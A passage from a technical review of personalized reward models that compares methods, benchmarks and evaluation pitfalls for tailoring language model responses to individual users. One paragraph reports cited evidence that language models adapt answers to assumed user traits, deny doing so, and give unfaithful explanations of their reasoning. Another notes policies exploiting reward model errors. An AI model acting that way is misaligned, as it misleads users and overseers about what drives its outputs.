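s = (1/m) · Σ (scores from the user's evaluations) + (1/n) · Σ (scores from similar users' evaluations)

Suppose the user's own evaluations average 7.0 for response A and 6.5 for B, while similar users' evaluations average 6.0 for A and 7.0 for B. Adding the two averages gives 13.0 for A and 13.5 for B, so including the similar users changes the higher-scoring response from A to B.

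Zhang and colleagues compared P-GenRM with other reward models on PersonalRewardBench:

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Global reward model with SynthesizeMe prompts | 69.8% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| P-GenRM with 16 own and 8 similar-user evaluations | 75.9% | | 68.1% | |

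Without pooling, P-GenRM scores an average of 2.3 percentage points higher than the reward model with SynthesizeMe prompts. Pooling adds another 3 points on average, though the table has this result only for the 8B model. VPL and PAL scored between 56.7% and 59.7%, well below the global model. The standard errors are about 2 points on Chatbot Arena and mostly under 1 on PRISM, so P-GenRM's lead without pooling is more convincing on PRISM.

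Similar users improve accuracy only if there aren't too many of them. When Zhang and colleagues used 16 similar users instead of 8, accuracy fell to 72.6% on Chatbot Arena and 64.6% on PRISM, slightly below P-GenRM without pooling. The formula gives similar users half the total weight regardless of their number, and the extra eight are less similar than the first eight.

Accuracy was only 66.9% and 57.7% when P-GenRM averaged evaluations based on eight similar users and used none based on the user's own choices. This is the best evidence that P-GenRM relies on information about the individual, since averaging eight evaluations should otherwise have raised accuracy. Three past choices seem to be enough, as accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four.

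There is little evidence from outside these datasets. Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM to rank six language models by their answers to personal questions from an online forum, then compared its rankings with those of three judge models that were given the users' detailed requirements. P-GenRM's rankings matched the judges' more closely than SynthesizeMe's did in all three subject areas, but each time by only 0.057, the smallest possible difference in rank correlation with six items.

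### Reading, correcting and moving the description

A written description lets users see what the system has inferred about them. A user described as a busy parent who prefers short answers could delete the reference to being a parent and keep the preference. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries, but did not test whether this improves predictions. Users may also dislike what they read. According to research reviewed in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people who saw the profiles that advertising systems had inferred about them were often surprised, and found some of the inferences useful and others creepy.

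A model can also use a text description written by another model, whereas a user vector works only with the model that produced it. Ryan and colleagues wrote SynthesizeMe prompts with one model and used them with another. Accuracy depended mainly on the model that read the prompt, and even prompts written by the small Llama 3.2 3B helped GPT-4o-mini. When they ran the whole method on seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, it improved accuracy in 12 of 14 tests. The exceptions were two Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, which may have been trained on that dataset.

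In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to write summaries that predict a user's later choices. With these summaries, the larger GPT-OSS-20B predicted 69.9% of choices between responses in one dataset, compared with 47.4% when it used its own summaries. The summaries transferred less reliably between kinds of task. Summaries of chat preferences predicted 74.9% of choices between news articles, but summaries of news reading predicted only 51.1% of choices between chat responses, about the same as guessing. The news someone reads may reveal little about how they like their questions answered.

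A readable description can still be wrong. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 language models by giving them three facts about an invented person and asking for personalized texts, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the person went beyond the evidence. On average, 10.5% of claims relied on stereotypes and 31.1% had no basis. Some of these tasks practically require invention, so the rates may be lower for personas inferred from choices. The busy parent in the example above is still the same kind of error.

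A written reason also may not be the one that determined the score. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites earlier evidence that language models adapt their answers to assumptions about the user, deny doing so when asked, and give unfaithful explanations of their reasoning. A user might therefore correct the persona without changing what actually determines the score.

Stricter checks can remove some of these errors. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) infers criteria from texts that a user has written, and keeps only the criteria that hold for nearly all of a sample of these texts. A criterion such as "is grammatical" would pass this check for most people, so the method also trains the model to write criteria that separate the user's own text from good imitations, which favours criteria specific to that user. *EpiPersona* (2026)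 keeps a learned vector for each user and turns it into a written preference for the situation at hand.

Writing an evaluation also takes longer than computing a number. On eight A100 graphics processors, P-GenRM took 14 minutes to judge the Chatbot Arena test set, and 23 minutes when it wrote 16 evaluations for the user and 8 for similar users. The increase is modest because the system reads each prompt once and writes many evaluations in parallel. Computation grows quickly when the reward model chooses among many responses. To score 16 responses in eight pairs, with 24 evaluations per pair, P-GenRM would have to write 192 evaluations for a single request, while a conventional reward model would compute 16 numbers.

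## Turning a user's reward into different responses

An accurate prediction of what a user prefers helps that user only if it changes what the policy writes. There are four main ways to make that happen:

| Method | Work done once for each user | Extra work for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a policy for each user | A training run, plus parameters to store | Loading the user's parameters |
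| Best-of-N sampling | Fitting or inferring a user vector | N − 1 more responses and N scores |
| Reward-guided decoding | Fitting or inferring a user vector | A reward for each candidate word at each step |
| Past choices in the policy's prompt | Storing the choices | Reading a longer prompt |

Fine-tuning adds almost no delay to a response but requires the most computation beforehand. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained one small policy for all users on eight A100 graphics processors for eight hours. Training a separate policy for each of a million users would take 640,000 processor-hours, even if each run needed only a hundredth as much computation. Merging the parameters of a few specialized policies, as Jang and colleagues did, avoids most of this training.

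Best-of-N sampling shifts computation to the time of the request. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports timings for a 7-billion-parameter policy on a single graphics processor. Generating 64 short responses took 0.65 seconds, and generating 64 long ones took about 11. Scoring 64 responses with a reward model of 7 or 8 billion parameters took another 2.4 seconds on average, partly because the scoring used less efficient software. The user also sees nothing until every response has been scored, whereas the other methods can display text as the policy generates it.

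Putting a user's past choices in the prompt requires no reward model. The choices make the prompt longer, but a server can process them once and reuse the result. *EXACT* (2026) describes a more compact method that uses the choices to infer which named attributes matter to the user, such as conciseness or vividness, and adds only those attributes to the prompt.

### Reward-guided decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, reward-guided decoding takes the policy's most likely next tokens and gives each candidate v the score

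score(v) = log π(v | x, y_so far) + λ · r_user(x, y_so far, v)

The first term is the log probability that the policy assigns to the token, and the second is the user's reward for the response up to and including that token. The system adds the highest-scoring token to the response and repeats the procedure.

Suppose a system scores each possible next word by adding λ times its reward to the natural log of its probability. "Simply" has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.2, while "Technically" has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1. At λ = 0.5, the scores are −0.59 and −0.70, so the system writes "Simply". At λ = 1, they are −0.49 and −0.20, so it writes "Technically".

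The score resembles the logarithm of the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, with λ in place of 1/β. But that formula uses the reward of a whole response, while here the reward model has to score partial ones. If it was trained only on finished responses, those scores may be unreliable. Scoring ten candidates per step over 300 tokens also requires 3,000 reward calculations.

Some methods use a reward designed for single tokens. GenARM trains a reward model that scores each token as it is generated. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) compares two policies, one fine-tuned for the user and one not, and rewards the tokens to which the fine-tuned policy assigns a higher probability than the other does. This method again requires a training run for each user.

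### Three ways to measure success

Most of the work covered so far reports reward accuracy and assumes that a more accurate reward model leads to better responses. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025, revised January 2026), Rezk, Pan and colleagues tested this assumption for reward-guided decoding by comparing reward accuracy with two other measures.

Policy accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the full decoding score, summed over all tokens, is higher for the chosen response. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 2 higher than the rejected one, but the policy gives it a log-probability 3 lower. At λ = 1, the rejected response has the higher decoding score by 1, so the pair is correct under reward accuracy but incorrect under policy accuracy.

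Policy accuracy is still measured on responses that already exist. The other measure compares what the guided policy writes with what the user wrote, mainly by ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If the policy writes a five-word title and shares three words with the user's six-word title, ROUGE-1 in its usual form is 2 × 3 / (5 + 6), or about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100.

No existing preference dataset contained such texts, so Rezk and colleagues built one, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and titles. The chosen response is the paper's real title, and the rejected one is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. They also used PRISM and TLDR, a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

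| Dataset | Training users (pairs each) | New users (pairs each) | Reward model | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 10 (2,097) | 31 (100) | 135 million parameters | 135 million to 1.7 billion |
| PRISM | 1,232 (22) | 139 (15) | 0.5 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 (49) | 126 (49) | 0.5 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |

Rezk and colleagues tested PReF, PAL, VPL, two ways of training LoRe, a personalized form of direct preference optimization, and a simple baseline with a small separate network for each user. They compared these personalized methods with global reward models, the unguided policy, and a policy that had eight of the user's past choices in its prompt. They picked those eight either at random or by retrieving the ones most similar to the current request.

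### Accurate rewards and unchanged responses

Reward accuracy was a poor guide to policy accuracy. Rezk and colleagues ranked methods by each measure and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. On TLDR, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the policy's size, and on PRISM it was between 0.17 and 0.29. With about eight methods to rank, τ has a standard error of almost 0.3, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But given these results, picking the method with the best reward accuracy is risky.

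On PRISM, the global reward model had a reward accuracy of 77.9%, higher than every personalized one (52.8% to 74.3%). These figures use one test pair per user, 139 in all, because policy accuracy took a lot of computation. On all the test pairs, the global model scored 64.5% and the best personalized one, PReF, scored 62.7%, so the global model still led, but by half as much. The 64.5% is close to what Cai and colleagues found for a global model.

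Rezk and colleagues report that VPL had the highest policy accuracy on PRISM despite its lower reward accuracy. Their appendix supports this only for the two smaller policies, where VPL led the global model by one or two points; with the larger policies, it trailed by less than one point. These differences mean little with 139 test pairs.

The results on Pref-LaMP are more striking. These are the figures for the 7-billion-parameter policy:

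| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided policy | | | 45.5 |
| Global reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Global reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 |
| Random past choices in the prompt | | 74.7% | 47.4 |
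| Retrieved past choices in the prompt | | | 48.9 |

LoRe and the global reward model differ by 19 points in reward accuracy, but the titles they produced matched the real ones equally well. The method with the highest policy accuracy produced some of the worst titles. Across methods, neither reward accuracy nor policy accuracy correlated positively with ROUGE-1 at any policy size.

Putting retrieved choices in the prompt scored 2.9 points higher than the best reward-guided method. It also scored 1.7 points higher with the 3-billion-parameter policy, but about 1.5 points lower with the two smaller ones. Small models seem to make poor use of examples in their prompts.

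Judging responses with the same reward model that guided them, as some earlier studies of guided decoding did, would have hidden these results. By that test, the global reward model improved on the unguided policy in 99.9% of cases, although its titles were only half a point closer to the real ones.

### How far the negative result reaches

Guidance worked in one case, LoRe on TLDR, where the policy's accuracy was 81% at every policy size, compared with 62% to 65% without guidance. Every other personalized reward model tested with guided decoding made the policy less accurate than it was without guidance. But TLDR users differ in simple ways, and Rezk and colleagues measured only how the guided policy ranked existing summaries, not what it wrote. Their formulas also divide the unguided policy's score by the length of the response, but not the guided policy's score. Since a sum of log-probabilities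 favors short texts, length may explain part of the difference between guided and unguided policies.

The reward models were small, and larger ones may give better guidance. LoRe's original results relied on embeddings from a much larger reward model. Zhang and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM to train a single policy that reads each user's past choices. Training raised the average rating that three judge models gave the policy's responses from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, above the 3.16 for a 70-billion-parameter policy without this training. But the experiment changed the policy's parameters instead of guiding its decoding. It also had no policy trained with a global reward for comparison, so the gain could have come from improvements that everyone would like.

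LoRe's ten-point lead over a global model on PRISM vanished when Lee and colleagues tested it, probably because of a known problem in how LoRe's published code prepares the data. Rezk and colleagues report that this problem prevents the code from reproducing LoRe's original PRISM figures. Model size does not explain the weak results.

The experiment tested only one form of guided decoding, which adds a reward to each candidate token. Rezk and colleagues reply that GenARM, whose reward model is built for single tokens, did no better. A simpler problem may be that λ was too small for the rewards to change many words. At each of the four policy sizes, the global reward model, LoRe and the average of the per-user networks had ROUGE-1 scores within 0.05 points of one another, and three such different reward models should not lead to the same titles if the rewards have much influence. If so, the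 experiment shows that this way of setting λ failed, and provides less evidence about the rewards themselves.

Matching a paper's title is also a narrow proxy for satisfaction, because a title depends mostly on what the paper is about and its author might be just as happy with another wording. In the preference pairs, a reward model can often reject the wrong title without any information about the author, because that title fits the abstract less well. This may be why the global models did so well.

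The same caution applies to the success of retrieved examples. An author's earlier title on a related subject is likely to share technical terms with the new one, and any set of real titles shows the policy what academic titles look like. Rezk and colleagues did not try prompts with another author's titles, so we can't tell from their result how much of the gain came from personalization.

Results from other ways of using a reward are similar. Ma and colleagues, who built Personalized RewardBench, ranked six general-purpose reward models by accuracy on that benchmark and by the quality of the responses they led to. A judge model rated the responses against a list of each user's requirements. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. When they measured accuracy on PRISM pairs instead, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.14.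 They present the higher figures as proof that their benchmark predicts real performance, but with six models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four.

### Training a policy to read a user's choices

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) trains a policy to use a list of someone's past choices, which an ordinary policy has not been trained to do. At each step, it samples a training user, puts a few of that user's choices in the prompt, and trains the policy on another choice by the same user. After training on many users, the policy should be able to adapt to a new one from the prompt alone.

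The loss comes from a relative of direct preference optimization. With c for the choices in the prompt, it is

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log[π(y⁺|x, c) / π_ref(y⁺|x, c)] − log[π(y⁻|x, c) / π_ref(y⁻|x, c)]

In direct preference optimization, β times h is the difference in reward between the two responses. The loss is therefore lowest when this difference is exactly one half for every pair, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

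The policy can also write a description of the user before it answers. The system can store and reuse this description, which takes less compute than rereading all the user's choices.

Singh and colleagues had no large collection of real choices about everyday questions, so they used language models to generate more than a million. The largest task involved 1,500 invented people who asked for things like recipes or travel advice. To make the answers differ, a model listed several points of view on a question and then wrote an answer from each. When an invented person's description gave no basis for a choice, the researchers picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the description to keep later choices consistent.

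On this task, GPT-4o read the persona of an unseen synthetic user and compared each policy's answers with those of the base model, Llama 3.2 3B:

| Policy | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|
| Base model with past choices in its prompt | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Policy trained on everyone's choices, with no user information | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | 90.3% |
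| Base model given the true persona | 90.9% |

The policy with no user information won 72.4% of the time, which means much of FSPO's advantage over the base model comes from better answers in general. FSPO won 82.6% of the time with eight past choices but 72.1% with four, no better than the unpersonalized policy. The written description helped a great deal, perhaps because the judge also used one.

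FSPO did even better on a task that involved adapting explanations to a person's education, winning 91.8% of comparisons on the harder version. These numbers are based on a judge model's estimates of how well the responses suit invented users.

The researchers also tested FSPO with 50 real people, recruited online from several continents. Each participant chose between two answers to each of nine questions, then compared FSPO's answers with a baseline's on eleven more. They preferred FSPO to the base model 68.2% of the time, and to a policy trained to imitate the synthetic answers 72.3% of the time. The researchers asked the base model to match FSPO's usual length and paragraph format, and kept the number of viewpoints equal in each pair of answers, so the result does not simply reflect longer or better-formatted answers.

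The participants did not see answers from the unpersonalized policy that won 72.4% with synthetic users, or answers that FSPO had written for someone else. As in PReF's test with volunteers, participants may have preferred the new answers for qualities that suit almost everyone.

Singh and colleagues also report a reward accuracy of 82.8% on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on pooled choices. No other method comes close to a 20-point gain on that dataset. If pairs from the same conversation turn were split between the prompt and the test, the policy could have inferred the ranking without learning the user's taste. The researchers do not say whether they kept such pairs together.

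### Selecting from 64 responses or steering one

Best-of-N sampling can succeed only if the policy sometimes writes what the user wants. To test this, Ma, Zhang and Zhao had a 7-billion-parameter policy write 64 responses to each request, with some of the user's history or a summary of it in the prompt. The nine datasets covered short texts such as headlines and tweets, long answers to questions, and explanations of why a product or place suits someone. An ideal selector, which always picked the response closest to a reference text for that user, kept improving as the number of responses rose to 64. Four general-purpose reward models captured at most 23% of the ideal selector's gain, and on long answers they did no better than taking the first response.

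The researchers' alternative, a factorized ranking model, has only 2.8 million parameters. While generating a response, the policy already computes internal numbers that represent the request, the user's history and the response. The ranking model turns those numbers directly into a score:

r_user(x, y) = f(h_request, h_history, h_response)

The researchers trained it to predict how closely each response matches the user's reference text, measured by ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order in both. Scoring 64 responses takes about 0.1 milliseconds if the system keeps the policy's internal numbers, and 0.13 seconds if it has to recompute them.

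With 64 responses to choose from, the ranking model beat the general reward models on all nine datasets. The gain over a single response was largest for explanations of Amazon products, where ROUGE-L rose from about 0.19 to 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 1. For news headlines, it rose only from 0.144 to 0.159. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned separately on each dataset beat the ranking model on all nine, but usually not by much.

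The ranking model can also steer a single response. When the policy is uncertain about the next token, the system calculates which change in the policy's internal numbers would raise the score, then makes the tokens that match that change more likely. This takes little more computation than writing one response, but it loses most of the gain from choosing among many responses. Steering did about as well as choosing the best of two to four responses for short texts and long answers, and the best of one or two for explanations. On the Amazon data, it kept only about a tenth of the gain from choosing among 64 responses. Results varied by dataset, with steered tweets scoring above the best of 64 and steered headlines scoring below a single sample.

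Even the small benefit of steering may come from avoiding random sampling. A steered response always uses the highest-scoring token, while the 64 responses used random sampling, which sometimes picks an unlikely word. The researchers did not report results for a response generated with neither steering nor random sampling. Making the steering ten times as strong changed ROUGE-L by less than 0.005 on every dataset, which suggests that steering had little effect on the text.

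Selection improves scores on this measure, but the gain depends very little on whose information the selector uses. On the three explanation datasets, Ma, Zhang and Zhao replaced each user's history or fitted parameters with someone else's when selecting a response. ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008, both for their own model and for versions of VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe. They suggest that the policy had already adapted its responses to the user information in its prompt, so the selector only had to identify a good match. The ranking model may also have learned what reference texts in each dataset have in common, such as their usual length and phrasing. The evaluation measured only word overlap; a test with real readers could show whether they notice the improvement.

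## Testing a personalized reward model on choices it has not seen

Reward accuracy only weakly predicts what a policy will write, but it is easy to measure and nearly every study reports it. An accuracy figure means little unless we know which pairs the researchers held out, what they compared the model with, and how predictable the users were.

### Splits and baselines

A personalized reward model has to work on new prompts from people in the training data, and on new people. Cai and colleagues tested both by putting half of the users in a seen group and half in an unseen group, then splitting each user's pairs in half. They trained the model on the first half of the seen users' pairs and used the second half to measure its accuracy on new prompts. For the unseen users, they fitted each user's vector on the first half and used the second half to measure the model's accuracy on new people.

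Splitting pairs at random can leak information about the test pairs into the training data. Suppose a PRISM user rates four answers to the same message at 90, 60, 40 and 10, which yields six pairs. If the training data includes the first answer beating the second and the second beating the third, the model can correctly rank the first above the third without learning anything about the user's taste. Eldagla and colleagues therefore kept all pairs from one conversation turn on the same side of the split. Ryan and colleagues also sorted each user's conversations by time and tested on the last 30%, since a deployed system can only learn from past conversations.

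The main baseline should be a global reward model, a single model fitted to everyone's choices, trained on the same pairs as the personalized one. On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues measured 59.0% accuracy for the general-purpose model they started from and 63.3% for a global reward model. On Community Alignment, the figures were 63.6% and 70.5%. Researchers who compare a personalized model only with the starting model could mistake these gains of four to seven points for the effect of personalization.

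Another check is to score each user's test pairs with a different user's vector. If accuracy stays the same, the vectors contain nothing useful about the individual.

### How a good average can hide a minority

Suppose a reward model predicts 75% of choices correctly for each of 80 users and 45% for each of the other 20. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69%, although its predictions for those 20 users are less accurate than a coin toss. If an update raised accuracy to 80% for the 80 users and lowered it to 30% for the other 20, the average would still rise to 70%.

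In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern among eight artificial users from PersonalLLM. Each user is a public reward model whose scores determine its choices. User 8 agrees with the majority only 33% of the time.

| Method | Average of all eight | User 2 | User 7 | User 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 72% | 82% | 58% | 35% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 81% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
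| Shared reward model with a vector for each user | 84% | 83% | 88% | 57% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 72% | 46% | 49% | 81% |

The shared model with user vectors had the best average accuracy, but separate models were much more accurate for user 8. Group Preference Optimization, which trains a small network to predict a user's choices from examples of earlier ones, had the same average as the global model but did poorly on different users. VPL's accuracy was the same as the global model's for all eight users, to the nearest percentage point. Either posterior collapse or a copying error would produce this result.

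When each user has only about 20 test pairs, the users with the lowest scores may have scored low by chance. It is safer to use the training pairs to identify a minority, for instance the users who most often choose against the global model, and then pool their test pairs. Twenty such users with 20 test pairs each give 400 pairs and a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

### How much accuracy is possible

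People's own inconsistency sets a ceiling of about 80%, based on the 68% of choices that participants repeated in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. To derive it, let q be the probability, the same for every pair, that a person picks their usual favorite. They then repeat a choice with probability a = q² + (1 − q)², so the best possible accuracy is

q = ½ · (1 + √(2a − 1))

The same formula gives 85% for choices that participants had first called much better, and 71% for those they had called slightly better.

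These figures are upper limits, because consistency probably varies from pair to pair. Suppose people always repeat their choice on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They would repeat 68% of their choices overall, and a perfect model would predict only 68% of them. The ceiling on accuracy therefore lies between 68% and 80%, if these ten participants are typical.

Dong and colleagues call the gap between this ceiling and a global model's accuracy the "room for personalization". On PRISM, where global models reach about 64%, it would be between 4 and 16 points. But part of that gap may come from preferences that everyone shares and the global model has not yet learned. On the summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the majority's choice matched each annotator's choice 81% to 87% of the time, but the global model predicted only 64% of choices. Better global training could close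 much of that gap.

### How the benefit depends on disagreement

Dong and colleagues compared eight approaches on three datasets, including the artificial preferences from *Personalized Soups* and the five most active annotators of the Reddit summaries. They trained most of the reward models from Llama 2 7B. These are the results with the largest training sets:

| | Personalized Soups data | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
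|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which any users disagree | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Accuracy of a global reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy of a separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Accuracy of a shared model with user vectors | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Best gain over the global model | 37 points | 14 points | 4 points |

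As the researchers expected, personalization helped most where users disagreed about nearly everything. But it helped less with the Reddit annotators than with PersonalLLM's artificial users, even though the annotators were deeply split more often. One likely reason is that the artificial users never contradict themselves, while some disagreement between real annotators comes from carelessness or indecision, which no user vector can predict. With only three datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of how much users disagree from the effect of how consistent each user is.

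Other methods did much worse. Adding the user's identifier to the prompt gave no gain over the global model on PersonalLLM or the Reddit data, and a one-point gain on the Personalized Soups data. A 7-billion-parameter model that was shown the user's three most relevant past choices scored close to 50% on all three datasets.

The test on new users covered only PersonalLLM. Group Preference Optimization reached 83% accuracy with 30 pairs from the new user and 85% with 100, as good as a separate model trained on that user's full data. The global model reached 74%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and briefly fine-tuning the global model on the new user's pairs gave 71% to 73%. It is unclear whether 30 pairs would be enough for real people, who are less consistent.

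The researchers also checked whether training on these preferences damaged the reward models' judgement of safety and reasoning. They used RewardBench, a standard test of general reward models, on which their starting model scored 92% for safety and 84% for reasoning.

| Training data | Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups data | Global | 70% | 58% |
| | Separate for each user | 82% | 77% |
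| PersonalLLM | Global | 83% | 75% |
| | Separate for each user | 88% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | Global | 87% | 83% |
| | Separate for each user | 93% | 84% |

The global models lost more than the personalized ones on every dataset, so the loss that Dong and colleagues call a "personalization tax" is more likely to come from the fine-tuning data than from personalization itself. Training one model on contradictory choices may be especially damaging, since the largest losses came from the data with the most disagreement.

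### Choices from real users: PersonalRewardBench

To build PersonalRewardBench, the dataset on which they tested SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues applied three filters to the choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM:

1. **Users.** They kept only people with at least five preference pairs, which removed more than 10,000 of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users.
2. **Prompts.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations for which reasonable users would not disagree about the best answer, such as many technical questions. Its decisions matched the researchers' own labels about 83% of the time.
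3. **Pairs.** Five language models judged each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers removed pairs on which all five agreed, because the choice was either obvious or probably a mistake.

The resulting dataset has 131 users and 1,338 pairs from Chatbot Arena, and 723 users and 16,705 pairs from PRISM. Half of the users are reserved for testing. The last 30% of each user's pairs are the test pairs, so a typical Chatbot Arena user, who has seven pairs, supplies only about two test pairs.

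The third filter makes the test harder but may also remove some of the most personal choices. Users with unusual tastes, like users who click the wrong button by mistake, would often pick the response that all five models reject.

Reward accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Group Preference Optimization | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
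| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Global reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |

This comparison favors the global model, which was trained on the unfiltered data. That data has far more pairs, including earlier choices by the test users. The result shows that a global model with plenty of data is hard to beat, but not that it would win with equal data. P-GenRM later beat a global model on these pairs.

### Pairs written to a rubric: Personalized RewardBench

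Personalized RewardBench is a separate dataset, despite its similar name. Ma and colleagues built it from 2,830 questions that people had asked online about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user and has a rubric of about five points that an answer should cover for that person. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it, so the pairs do not record anyone's choice.

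Five annotators then divided up the responses and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers rewrote any that the annotators found unsatisfactory. The final ratings were:

| | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |
| Following the user's rubric | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |

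(The ranges are across the three subject areas.)

The chosen and rejected responses differed by far the most in how well they followed the rubric. But the rejected responses also scored lower on every measure of general quality, so a model could often pick the right response without knowing anything about the user.

Gemini 3 Flash got the best result without any information about the user, scoring 75.94% on lifestyle questions, 75.51% on society and 72.36% on the arts. An unpersonalized model should score 50% if the dataset measures only personalization, so accuracy on this dataset also reflects general quality. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that personal rubrics overlap with what most people want, such as clear structure and practical advice. Gemini may also have had an advantage because it wrote the responses. When the researchers gave it the rubrics, its accuracy rose to 98–99%.

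Writing style also helps predict the correct choice. Simple classifiers that used only the frequency of words like "the" and "of", or features such as sentence length and punctuation, were 61% to 65% accurate after training on part of the data. These scores are well above 50%, though Ma and colleagues take them as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. Stronger evidence against one is that rewriting all the responses in different words changed six reward models' average accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

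Larger reward models were not reliably more accurate. In the InternLM2 family, average accuracy was 54% with 1.8 billion parameters, 71% with 7 billion and 66% with 20 billion. The Skywork models scored 67% with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and 69% with 8 billion. Since none of these models received information about the user, the results do not show whether size helps a model use such information. Adding a user's past questions to the prompt generally lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned those questions into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and often passed the original level.

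Ma and colleagues found modest rank correlations between reward models' accuracy on Personalized RewardBench and the quality of the resulting responses (0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning). The correlations for the Chatbot Arena part of PersonalRewardBench were lower, at 0.09 and 0.03. But with only six reward models, a single model can change these correlations considerably. The smallest InternLM2 model, for example, ranked last on Personalized RewardBench but second in response quality under both methods.

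The paper's most impressive figures, 0.92 and 0.93, come from a measure that gives most of the weight to first place, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model ranked first on every list. The reinforcement learning also had no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Two of the six policies were worse than the untrained one, so the ranking partly reflects how badly each reward model fails when a policy exploits its errors.

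### From rubrics to people's own choices

A pair of responses made using a rubric can test whether a reward model recognizes a response that meets a stated need. A model that fails this test, even with the rubric in its prompt, is unlikely to serve users well. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a model will serve them well.

The contrast between the responses is artificial because one was written to cover the rubric's points and the other to avoid them, whereas two ordinary answers would each cover some. Using the rubric also assumes that the user's needs are known, but real users may value something they never mentioned, or pick a shorter answer that skips a point they asked for.

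People may not prefer a response that uses what is known about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own past questions. When a model received an ordinary instruction to use its memories of the person where relevant, participants preferred its answer 39% of the time and an answer written without memories 42% of the time. The rest were ties.

Other people's ratings cannot replace the user's own judgments. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained annotators agreed only moderately about the quality of personalized responses, and that reward models trained to predict their ratings reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3. The paper concludes that responses should ideally be judged by the user they are meant for.

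### Four responses and four requests

The design of *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) removes the influence of general quality. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then read all four and wrote a request to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one request was for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

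Each response is therefore right for one request and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignores the stated preference ranks the four responses the same way every time, so it scores exactly 50% on pairs and picks the best of four exactly 25% of the time, regardless of the quality of the responses. Personalized RewardBench doesn't guarantee that such a model scores at chance, because each of its pairs has only one user.

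Of 24 reward models, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did best on pairs, with 69.97% accuracy. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model did best at picking one response out of four, with 49.27%, but it was sensitive to wording. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each request with the same meaning, and the Qwen model ranked the responses identically for all three only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. Rephrasing a persona might also change the scores in methods that describe the user in words.

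RMGAP contains no users and its requests state the preference, so it tests whether a reward model can apply a stated preference, which is easier than inferring one from past choices. All of its text is synthetic, so the results may not hold for requests that people write themselves.

### Why published results conflict

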